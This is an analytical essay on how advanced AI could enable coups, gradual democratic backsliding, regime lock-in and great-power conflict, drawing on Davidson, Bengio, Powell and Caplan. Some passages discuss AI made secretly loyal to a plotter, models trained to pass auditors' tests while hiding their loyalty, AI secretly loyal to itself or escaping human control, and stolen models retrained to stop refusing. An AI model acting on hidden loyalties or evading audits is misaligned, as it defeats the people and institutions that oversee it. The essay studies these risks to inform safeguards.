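Under this plan, an opposition party could ask an AI as good as the president's how to resist a decree. The party would also need as much computing power as the president, and it would have to be able to trust the answers. A system secretly loyal to one person could work well for that person and deliberately give opponents worse advice.

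A president could cut off Congress's and the courts' access to the AI during a crisis by classifying the system or pressuring its developer. To prevent this, they would need their own contracts and computers before the crisis began. Even then, a legislature whose members support the president may not want to use its access.

### How the same tools speed up backsliding

AI could also help a leader dismantle a democracy gradually, without robot soldiers. A leader doing this usually has to contend with courts, parties and the press. Davidson told AXRP that Hugo Chávez's opponents in Venezuela once jailed him, though he later won an election and became an autocrat. A leader with much better AI than his opponents could look for gaps in the constitution, plan his alliances and test his propaganda faster than they could respond.

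A leader with AI officials would also need fewer allies. Leaders who govern through human officials must give reasons their supporters can accept, which limits how openly they can grab power. Davidson argues that AI officials would remove much of this limit. A leader could use them to watch critics, censor the press and pick out opponents for investigation, without officials questioning whether it was right. A leader who had relied on a party to win office could then stop sharing power with it.

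Persuasive AI may come early. Davidson recalls studies in which AI was nearly as persuasive as the most persuasive humans, including a University of Zurich experiment on a Reddit debating forum. Filan understood that the Zurich experiment would probably never be published, because the forum forbids AI from posing as people. Persuading people on a forum is different from winning an election, but a government could send millions of tailored messages at little cost.

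Forethought proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests. This would be hard to enforce, since a message that explains a new benefit to voters may also help the governing party win. Someone misusing AI could also divide the work into requests that each look innocent. Forethought therefore wants developers to record how officials use the systems, so that reviewers can look for patterns across many sessions. Those records would reveal much about a government's plans, and a president would have both good and bad reasons to keep them secret.

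If the leader later had an army of loyal robots, he might never have to use it violently. Davidson imagines a president who ignores one court order after another while everyone knows his drones could clear the streets. The president would show as little force as possible so that people would still see him as legitimate. There might then never be a night like the one in Seoul, when everybody knew something had gone wrong.

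### Slow armies, rival AI and disobedient machines

Armed forces adopt new equipment slowly and test it carefully. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this but expect competition with other countries to make them less cautious, especially if AI starts producing new weapons very quickly. They add that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so one using military robots could succeed even if most of the army remained human. They explain convincingly why armed forces would hurry, but are less convincing about how quickly they could deploy robots, since factories still have to build them. A leader could use AI against his opponents in government much sooner than he could replace his infantry.

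Davidson told AXRP that a company attempting a secret takeover might also find it too difficult to make all of an army's AI systems secretly loyal, because a modern army would have hundreds of different systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. This would be particularly hard if contractors had humans check the designs and the army was already looking for Chinese sabotage. A president who openly demanded obedience would not have this problem.

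Other agencies and political opponents will also have AI that they could use to defend themselves, but Davidson argues that good advice doesn't give anyone control of the machines. If the president decides which software runs on the army's robots, an opponent with an equally capable AI can't install his own. Similarly, an outside AI can recommend what an automated ministry should do but has no legal authority to decide. Wide access to AI therefore protects better against one group having sole access than against a leader having an AI workforce loyal to him.

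AI could also strengthen oversight. An overworked congressional committee could use it to read every contract and order an agency produces. Forethought recommends several such uses, including systems that alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. The alerts help only if the people who receive them can act on them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that governments may not want to buy a system that might report on them.

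A leader could remove many of these safeguards on his way to power. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that some, such as contracts, are hard to remove alone because changing them requires both parties' consent. It also argues that many people who would take power if it were easy would not spend years creating the opportunity. The second argument seems reasonable for a chief executive who has never thought about a coup, but it is less reassuring about a president who is already ignoring the courts.

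Finally, the AI might not obey its would-be ruler. Filan argued that a company able to build a secretly loyal AI should worry that the AI was secretly loyal to itself. Davidson disagreed, arguing that a company could train its model to pass the auditors' tests, then trust the results of its own stricter tests, which it had never trained the model to pass. But he conceded that a plotter would have to spread his AI through the army faster than he otherwise would, and that real fear of losing control might stop him.

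A president's fear that his robot army might be disloyal could prevent a coup only if he felt it beforehand. Davidson argues that a president who wrongly believed the army was loyal could use it to overthrow the government and lose control of it only afterwards.

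## How a national breakdown could endanger the rest of the world

A ruler who seized power in the country with the best AI would first endanger that country's citizens. The harm could spread to other countries in at least five ways.

| Path | Lead it needs | Who is in danger | Deliberate aggression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion or conquest | Modest for coercion, overwhelming for conquest | Dependent countries; humanity only if conquest succeeds almost everywhere | Yes |
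| Lock-in of a regime | None at home, overwhelming for the world | The country's citizens; humanity if no rival is left | Not always |
| Reckless development | None, if the AI is dangerous enough | Humanity | No |
| Loss of custody | A lead over whoever takes the AI | Usually some countries; humanity if the AI can help make weapons of mass destruction | Not by the state |
| Spread of autocracy | Enough for the country's power to rise visibly | Many countries; humanity only indirectly | No |

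The severity of the outcome depends on whether people could recover. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. They call it existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, and they count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step toward such an outcome doesn't support all the others. For example, proof that AI could start a regional war would not show that people could never rebuild afterwards.

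### Coercion and conquest

A new ruler could pressure other countries without using force. Towards the end of the Second World War, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade makes countries dependent on one another and that a government can exploit this dependence. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) found that two countries engage and negotiate more when one gains power to hurt the other by disrupting trade. They also found that countries expecting a dispute rearrange their trade to gain more of this power.

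If foreign banks, hospitals and armies relied on the leading country's AI, a usurper there could threaten to cut them off unless their governments recognised his regime or handed over exiled opponents. A lead of months might be enough if every other supplier's systems were clearly worse. But Liu and Yang's results don't show that such threats succeed, because governments can negotiate without giving in. The threatened countries might also switch to Chinese models or run older ones themselves. An elected president can make the same threats, and a breakdown adds to the danger mainly by silencing the judges, legislators and voters who might have objected.

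*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes slower ways to turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. The leading country could buy up scarce minerals and the best sites for power stations, build solar farms on the high seas, file huge numbers of patents or shape international rules to suit itself. Other governments would have time to resist but might not recognise the danger, because these steps could look like ordinary business.

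Conquest would be much harder. The ruler would have to disable other countries' nuclear weapons, including those on submarines, before anyone could fire them, and then control hostile populations on several continents. Fearon argues that countermeasures can protect a nuclear deterrent, and that argument applies whoever governs the attacking country. AI would remove one restraint, because a ruler with an army of machines wouldn't have to justify soldiers' deaths to their families.

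MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that AI could let a government commit itself irrevocably to a threat, even one that would be ruinous to carry out. This would make both an aggressor's ultimatum and a defender's promise of nuclear retaliation more believable, and it is hard to say which side would gain more.

The breakdown could also end the country's lead in AI. After Hitler took power in 1933, Germany drove out many of its Jewish scientists. One of them, the physicist Hans Bethe, later helped the United States build the atomic bomb. A regime that distrusted its AI researchers might lose them in the same way, although it would need them less once AI did most of the research.

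### A regime that nobody can remove

*Lock-in* means a situation that becomes extremely hard to reverse. "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considers whether a dictatorship could achieve it. In highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, and the Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991.

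Caplan thinks that to last, a totalitarian regime needs successors who still believe in the system, so it has to shield them from foreign ideas. But if it shields them too well, it falls behind freer countries. If there were no free countries to compete against, it could shield them without falling behind. He therefore sees movement towards world government as the main political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem as the main technological one.

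AI could help a regime guard against threats from both inside and outside the country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a ruler could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing his AI workforce with fresh copies, so that its loyalty never changed. AI could also search surveillance data for dissenters, and reliable lie detection could expose plotters among his associates. If one country became much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, it would be a world government in practice, even if nobody had agreed to one. It might do this without invading anybody, by outgrowing the others, as Davidson describes.

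These tools would have to work extremely well. Small yearly risks add up for a dictatorship as they do for a democracy. A dictatorship with a 2% yearly risk of falling has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and about one chance in 600 million of lasting 1,000. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07%. Better surveillance might prevent revolts, but the regime would also have to avoid quarrels among the ruler's heirs, economic ruin and mistakes in its own AI.

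A regime that relied on a workforce of identical AI copies would face a new form of Caplan's dilemma. If it never upgraded its AI, a rival that kept improving its own would overtake it. If it did upgrade, it would have to check the loyalty of each new version, and one error could end its rule. Only a regime without serious rivals could safely stop improving its AI. The ruler would also have to decide whom the AI should obey after his death, and people who disliked his choice would have a reason to act while he was alive.

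A reader who replied to Caplan's 2005 post raised a political objection: dictators often use a foreign enemy as an excuse for taking extraordinary powers, and a world ruler would have no such enemy to blame for his subjects' hardships. But a ruler whose police were machines would have less need of an excuse to take those powers.

On Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and the estimate covers every possible cause, so the chance of it happening through a breakdown in the leading AI country must be smaller. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the problem below the most urgent ones because several unlikely things would have to happen. The regime would first have to dominate a large part of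 the world and then entrench itself.

A regime could lock in its rule over one country without any lead in AI over other countries, and this would be terrible for the people who lived there. Other countries could keep developing, and their example and the exiles they take in could preserve alternatives. They can therefore best prevent worldwide lock-in before the regime dominates them, by keeping AI of their own that is nearly as good as the regime's.

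### Reckless development

A regime could also endanger humanity without intending to harm other countries. If the new ruler dismissed the officials who test AI systems and jailed the journalists who wrote about accidents, engineers might stop reporting problems. The ruler might also order them to release a system before they understood it. If that system then escaped human control, or helped somebody make a dangerous virus, the damage would spread to other countries.

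A national breakdown could endanger the rest of the world if the country's AI is capable enough to cause a worldwide disaster, even if the country has no lead over others. But a large lead would make the damage harder to contain. Bengio argues that if several laboratories had comparable systems, a rogue AI would face others at least as capable. If the laboratory that built it was far ahead, the rogue AI might become the dominant power on the planet.

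Bengio expects dictators to make less safe decisions because nobody corrects them and they put their own power first. He explains their overconfidence by comparing them to a machine-learning system that uses only the most likely explanation of its data. He compares democracies to a Bayesian system, which weighs every plausible explanation by its probability.

Suppose the evidence gives a new AI system a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A ruler who considers only the likelier outcome will release it. But the system should not be released if the disaster would do more than nine times as much harm as a safe system would do good, because the expected harm would then exceed the expected benefit.

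In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, Caplan (2007) describes the economist Ludwig von Mises's argument that a dictator's selfish motives hardly affect policy. Mises reasoned that the people will overthrow a dictator who ignores public opinion, so dictatorships and democracies with the same public opinion will choose the same policies. Caplan replies that Mises seriously overestimated how much the fear of revolution restrains dictators. An army of obedient machines would give dictators even less reason to fear revolution.

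Some historical evidence supports Bengio. In the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Mao Zedong tried to industrialise China rapidly. Local officials afraid to admit failure falsely reported enormous harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. In a review of two books on Chinese autocracy, Caplan wrote that the campaign was far worse than most experts had thought. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that functioning democracies with a free press don't have major famines, because newspapers report hunger early and voters punish governments that ignore it.

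The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident is a closer comparison with AI. Tests at another Soviet plant three years earlier had revealed a dangerous flaw in the design of the control rods. The operators at Chernobyl did not know how serious the flaw was, and the rods contributed to the explosion.

But democracies have also taken reckless risks with dangerous technology. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. American voters could remove their president, but they couldn't judge the safety of a secret weapons programme. Open criticism may therefore protect people more than elections do, and a secret AI project could lack such criticism even in a healthy democracy.

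Selfishness might make a dictator careful to prevent an AI from taking over the country, because it would remove him from power. He could also shut down a suspicious system without waiting for a court or a committee, and Bengio accepts that dictators can act more quickly. But he would first have to hear about the problem, and his subordinates may be afraid to tell him. He would also have less reason to worry about a virus that mainly killed foreigners.

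These examples make Bengio's claim plausible, but they do not establish it as a general rule. His essay supports it with reasoning but no historical comparison. A proper test would compare how often democracies and dictatorships had serious accidents with similar technologies, and account for accidents that dictatorships hid.

Other countries might copy the regime's recklessness. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if safety measures slow progress, the countries most willing to skip them can get ahead, and more careful countries may lower their standards to keep up. A breakdown could start this process in the country whose rules had influenced everyone else's. Other countries could limit the damage with defensive AI, such as the systems Bengio wants his network of laboratories to develop. Engineers inside the regime could refuse to cooperate or leak a warning, but both would become riskier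 as the regime tightened control.

### Losing custody during turmoil

During a struggle for power, nobody may be sure who controls the country's most dangerous systems. Nuclear weapons offer some precedents.

In April 1961, four French generals who opposed Algerian independence launched a coup in Algiers against President Charles de Gaulle. French scientists were then preparing the country's fourth nuclear test in the Algerian Sahara. Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts the story that they rushed to detonate the device before the generals could seize it. Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire* gives a more cautious version from the French strategist Bruno Tertrais, who argues that a test was already due but the coup led officials to hold it sooner, on 25 April, despite poor weather and doubts about their preparations. The coup collapsed within a day of the test.

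The Soviet coup of August 1991 involved a much larger arsenal. On 18 August, hardliners isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea. At 4:32 p.m. they cut off the officers guarding his "nuclear briefcase", which held the codes for a nuclear strike. The Moscow Times reports that his connection did not work again until the early hours of 22 August, after the coup had failed. The alleged plotters included the defence minister, who probably had his own briefcase.

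Experts disagreed about how dangerous this was. Gorbachev set up a commission to find out whether the plotters could have evaded the controls and launched an attack (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Asks New Safeguards on A-Arms Use*, 1991). Later that month, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, called Soviet safeguards much stricter than those of any other nuclear power. But US Senator Sam Nunn, who discussed the controls with Gorbachev on 2 September, was not reassured (National Security Archive, 2021).

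Individual officers may have provided another safeguard. In a book review quoted on the blog Vukutu, R. W. Johnson writes that General Yuri Maksimov, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, agreed with the heads of the navy and air force to disobey any launch order from the plotters. This is a second-hand account published twenty years later. If it is true, a few people had the power to refuse, as some soldiers did in Seoul.

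*Warheads and Soviet Chaos* (Kramer, 1991) explains that Western governments feared in 1991 that the leaders of the Soviet coup might order a nuclear launch, and that ethnic conflict might let someone seize nuclear weapons in outlying regions. The second fear was reasonable. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) describes shots being fired at a Russian crowd as it tried to storm a plane that was moving nuclear weapons to a safer place.

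If the government of a country with frontier AI broke down, usurpers might take over the official systems, and a faction, a foreign spy or an employee might steal the model weights while the guards were unsure whom to obey. The theft would matter only if the AI were better than anything the thief already had. If the country led by some months, that would be true for almost any thief, though the advantage would not last.

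No plotter in these crises used a nuclear weapon, but that is limited comfort because model weights differ from warheads. Officials can notice when a warhead is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. France could keep its device from the generals by exploding it, whereas deleting one copy of a model leaves any other copies intact. Many people can also use a stolen model at the same time, while a warhead can be used only once. The thief may also be able to retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

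Model weights are less dangerous than warheads in other ways. A stolen model is useless without chips to run it, and a faction that had fled the capital might struggle to keep control of a large data centre. Better systems may overtake the model within a year, while a warhead can remain deadly for decades. Engineers can also encrypt the weights and divide the key among several people, so no single official can use a stolen copy. This protection is weaker while the model is in use, because the computers running it must decrypt the weights.

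A government would have to arrange these protections in advance. It could split the key among officials who answer to different branches and agree on conditions for shutting down the data centres. Anthropic could not reach or switch off the version of Claude that the Pentagon had installed, so a developer might be unable to help once a usurper had his own copy. A rival government that stole the weights might only change the balance of power, but terrorists who stole a model that could guide them through making a pandemic virus would endanger everyone, even though the government that lost the model had attacked nobody.

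### How autocracy could spread

A country's political system can influence others even when its government doesn't try to export it. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that abrupt changes in power among leading states, which he calls hegemonic shocks, explain much of the spread of democracy, fascism and communism in the twentieth century. He describes three ways these shocks spread political systems.

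Shifts in the power of leading countries can change how other countries are governed in three ways. The first is coercion. The Soviet Union imposed communism on Eastern Europe after its victory in the Second World War. The second is influence through trade, aid and patronage. As Gunitsky explains in *Aftershocks*, the Soviet collapse cut off support to many African rulers in the early 1990s and left their regimes less secure. The third is imitation. When a country suddenly becomes much more powerful, people elsewhere take this as evidence that its system works. Imitation needs no aggression or even any effort from the leading power.

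Gunitsky tested the theory with data from 1900 to 2000. For three powers, he estimated how countries' Polity scores, which run from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy, moved with changes in that power's share of the leading states' combined strength. He took account of each country's income, growth, neighbours and political history. *Robustness Checks*, the supplement to his article, gives the following results, with standard errors in brackets:

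| Leading power | Effect of last year's change in share | Effect of average yearly change over five years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +1.1 (0.3) | +11.7 (1.8) |
| Nazi Germany | −6.0 (4.2) | −31.1 (12.5) |
| Soviet Union | −4.5 (1.1) | −23.7 (4.4) |

Other countries tended to become more democratic as American power grew and less democratic as German or Soviet power grew. The German figures are the least reliable because they are based on about 500 observations, compared with about 7,000 for the United States, and the one-year German effect could easily be due to chance.

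The average effects are also modest. If the shares are measured from 0 to 1, a power whose share rose by 5 percentage points a year for five years would change the typical country's score by about 0.6 points if that power were the United States, 1.6 if it were Germany and 1.2 if it were the Soviet Union. Averages like these can result from a few countries changing completely while many hardly change.

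Domestic reforms may cause hegemonic shocks as well as result from them, a possibility the political scientist David Edelstein raises in an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of the book. The obvious example is the Soviet Union, where Gorbachev's reforms came before the collapse. If a breakdown weakened the United States in the same way, few countries would imitate its new regime.

None of the three powers changed from democracy to autocracy while it led the world. Germany comes closest, because it abandoned democracy in 1933 and then became much stronger. By analogy, an American autocracy would be most likely to spread its system if AI gave it sudden economic or military success after the breakdown. Gunitsky measures power by factors such as economic output, armed forces and industry, so a lead in AI would count only once it affected these.

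V-Dem sharply lowered its rating of the United States for 2025, while most countries' scores barely changed. This doesn't contradict Gunitsky, because American power did not change abruptly that year and political systems may take longer than a year to respond.

Waves also recede. Gunitsky argues that a shock can push countries into democracy before they have the conditions to sustain it, so some soon return to autocracy. An autocratic wave might recede for a similar reason in countries with strong courts, parties and newspapers. The Allies defeated the powers behind the fascist wave in 1945, before it had time to fade by itself.

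Some democracies would survive even a large wave of democratic breakdowns, so this path threatens many countries but does not directly threaten humanity as a whole. It could still make the other paths more dangerous, because fewer democracies would remain to counterbalance the one that broke down first.

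## How rival states respond to one country's lead

China has reason to fear a large American lead in AI even if American democracy stays healthy. If its leaders expected such a lead, they would have to decide whether to act while they still could.

### Why a promise of restraint may fail

Suppose the United States expects AI to make it much stronger and promises to treat China fairly afterwards. Nobody can enforce the promise, and China knows in advance that a stronger United States could get better terms by breaking it. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. It can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off, even if each understands the other perfectly.

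Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, starts from the fact that war is destructive, so there is always some peaceful bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. He compares war to a contract dispute, in which both parties save money by going to an arbitrator instead of a court. This only works if the loser has to accept the result, and no arbitrator can hold a great power to a bargain.

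In each period of Powell's model, two states divide a benefit worth 1. State 1 is growing stronger, but state 2 is still strong enough to fight.

- *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value a state puts on a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. A patient state has a *δ* close to 1.
- *B* = 1/(1 − *δ*) is the present value of all the benefits, now and in future.
- *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are the amounts that each state could secure for itself by force, starting in period *t*.

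To prevent an attack, state 1 can give away the whole benefit this period, which is worth 1. But from next period it will never accept less than *M*₁(*t*+1), because it could take that much by force. The most it can credibly promise for the future is therefore *δ*[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)]. State 2 fights if *M*₂(*t*) is more than these two amounts together. Since 1 + *δB* = *B*, the condition for fighting becomes

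*δM*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

Bargaining between two states breaks down when one state's gain in strength over a single period is greater than what the two save by not fighting.

Let Δ be the amount by which state 1's chance of winning a war will rise next period, and *d* the fraction of the benefit that the war destroys. If both states are very patient, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

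Suppose a leading state and its rival are evenly matched (*p* = 0.5), war would destroy a fifth of the benefit (*d* = 0.2), and AI is about to raise the leading state's chance of winning to 0.8 (Δ = 0.3). If the rival fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the benefit in each period. If it waits, the leading state could expect to win 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by force and will demand at least that. That would leave the rival at most 0.36, so it attacks now. If AI raised the leading state's chance only to 0.7, waiting would leave the rival 0.44, and it would keep the peace.

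The risk of war depends on how fast power shifts as well as how much. When power shifts gradually, the stronger state can make generous concessions to its rival along the way, and these may be enough to prevent a war. AI that improved itself within months would leave little time for such concessions.

War between nuclear powers looks irrational on this calculation. If the states are evenly matched, the leading state's chance of winning can rise by at most 0.5, so a patient rival gains nothing from a war that destroys more than a third of the benefit, and a nuclear war would destroy far more. The danger is greater with less destructive attacks, and in a crisis where one side thinks it can disarm the other.

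A compromise can also make the problem worse. Fearon, whose work Powell builds on, identified cases in which a concession shifts the military balance and leads to further demands. If China limited its data centres in return for a share of the benefits from American AI, it would be less able to insist on that share later.

### When the next government may break the promise

One reason bargains fail, according to Powell, is that one Congress cannot bind another. Elections exist to let voters change the government, so a democracy has this problem even when it works well.

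In the earlier example, the rival expects 0.40 from war. Suppose the current American government promises it 0.45, but a later government might break the promise and leave the rival with 0.36. The rival should accept only if it thinks the promise has at least a 44% chance of lasting. Even if each new government were 80% likely to keep the promise, the chance that four in a row would do so is only 41%.

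A rival state has little reason to expect an American promise about AI to last, since one made to Britain, a wartime ally, about atomic energy lasted less than two years. In September 1944, President Franklin Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that their countries would continue to work together on atomic energy after the war. Roosevelt died the following April, and in 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the agreement, passed a law that ended the cooperation.

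Democracies have some advantages in making promises. They debate policy in public, which gives other countries warning of changes, and a treaty is harder to reverse than one leader's word. But a president can still withdraw from a treaty. In 2002, George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved thirty years earlier.

Bengio's warning adds to the difficulty because China would have to consider the possibility of a president who ignored Congress and the courts, and who might inherit much better AI, as well as the next elected president. Signs of democratic decline in the United States could therefore make China more willing to act before any breakdown happened.

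### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan for an international authority to control atomic energy. The authority would own or manage uranium mines and any plant that could make material for bombs. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

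The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would destroy their bombs first and settle the controls later. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm without knowing whether Soviet scientists had stopped work. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

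A better offer than Baruch's might not have persuaded Stalin to give up the bomb. He had started a crash programme to build one in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. The American monopoly did not make Stalin obedient either. In June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, and President Truman responded by flying in supplies. The United States had only about 50 bombs at the time, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

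The United States, rather than the Soviet Union, had a reason to attack early, because its rival was about to become stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Truman never adopted the idea. In 1950 the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he talked publicly about a preventive attack.

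American intelligence estimated in July 1949 that the Soviet Union would probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, using a copy of an American design that spies had helped it obtain. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the test a few days later.

The monopoly therefore ended without a war, but four differences make this weak evidence about AI:

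- The United States already had the bomb when the contest began. A decisive lead in AI would still be under development, so a rival might hope to stop it in time.
- The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons in 1946. The United States and China both can now, which makes a preventive attack much more dangerous for whoever tries it.
- The value of the American monopoly could only fall as the Soviet programme advanced. A lead in AI could grow if the systems improved themselves, even though the American lead is now a matter of months.
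- A bomb has one use. The same data centre can serve ordinary customers in the morning and train a military system at night, so a rival would find it harder to tell what it was facing.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would try to stop a rival from building an AI system that could dominate it. It could escalate from spying on the project to secretly corrupting the model's training, attacking the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bombing the building. If every state expects this response, none should make a bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

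Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they suggest ways to make it more stable. For example, governments could agree in advance on which responses are more serious than others, and build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Sabotage is much less destructive than war, so by Powell's logic a smaller shift in power could justify it, but only if the sabotage secures a lasting share of the benefits. A cyberattack that delays a project by three months doesn't, so the rival would have to attack again and again, and each attack could lead to retaliation.

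Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. They think missiles might be, but find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They make an exception if one side could plainly see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk again to avoid permanent inferiority. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reach a similar conclusion about sabotage in a 2025 reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

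### Whether rivals can see enough to act

Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly what the other is doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

Even a good intelligence agency could raise many false alarms. Suppose 5% of large training runs are real attempts to gain dominance, and the agency identifies 90% of them but also flags 10% of ordinary runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 ordinary ones. Only about a third of its alarms would be right, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a commercial project.

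Supporters of deterrence can answer that states have always acted on imperfect information. Satellites can detect large data centres, which need enormous amounts of electricity, and a project with thousands of employees is hard to hide from spies. This evidence is good for estimating a rival's computing power, but it reveals much less about what the rival is training. A better algorithm could suddenly improve a rival's AI without any new buildings, and satellites would not show a model that a company was holding back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Producing atomic bombs also required huge plants, yet American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by almost four years.

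Agreed inspections would give both sides better information. But a state that expects sabotage will hesitate to show inspectors where its most important computers are, because an attacker could use the same information. Without inspections, the fear of sabotage gives each side a reason to hide its work, which makes the other side's estimates less accurate.

Rendall and colleagues warn that poor information could also cause a war by leading both sides to expect to win a confrontation, particularly if one had secretly broken into the other's systems. AI could speed up such a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that feared a disarming strike might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as Dead Hand.

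### The argument that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against a US race for superintelligence. The case for racing usually assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, China also understands what it would lose and has reason to stop the United States before it succeeds. The same military advantage that motivates the race therefore makes conflict likely. A race would also leave less time to learn how to control the systems, and the winner might lose its own democracy to whoever commanded them.

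The leading country and its rival may face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would prefer to hold back if it were confident the other would too. Suppose each state gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone and wins, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Racing alone is worth less than both holding back because it risks war and losing control of the AI. Each state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If winning alone were worth 5, each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

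Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how good winning would be. Someone who expects to control the first superintelligence and sees little danger of war will put the value above 4. Katzke and Futerman's argument is also weaker if governments don't believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely but also make those officials careless about safety.

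The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed combining a race with cooperation. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he suggests that the United States should wait until it has clearly won and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on its AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. This plan faces the commitment problem, because the United States would give its guarantee when it had the least need to keep it. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes China will not attack first. Aschenbrenner himself mentions wanting to avoid last-ditch sabotage.

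In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues describe three risks: the United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of the AI that won it. Earlier arms races lacked the third risk. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so the United States has a selfish reason to share its safety research with rivals. It did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

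They also question whether a race is under way. China does not talk or act in public as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the early nuclear programmes. They cite the American decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China as evidence that Washington is not racing consistently either. Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government with a secret programme would behave the same way. American policy has also become stricter since the H200 decision. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

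### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

The Chinese and US governments began to discuss AI within their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the first such discussion on 24 September. Two days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the next round will be in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

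Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The main result for AI was an understanding that a human must be involved before either country launches a major military operation. Bessent announced it on television the next day (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

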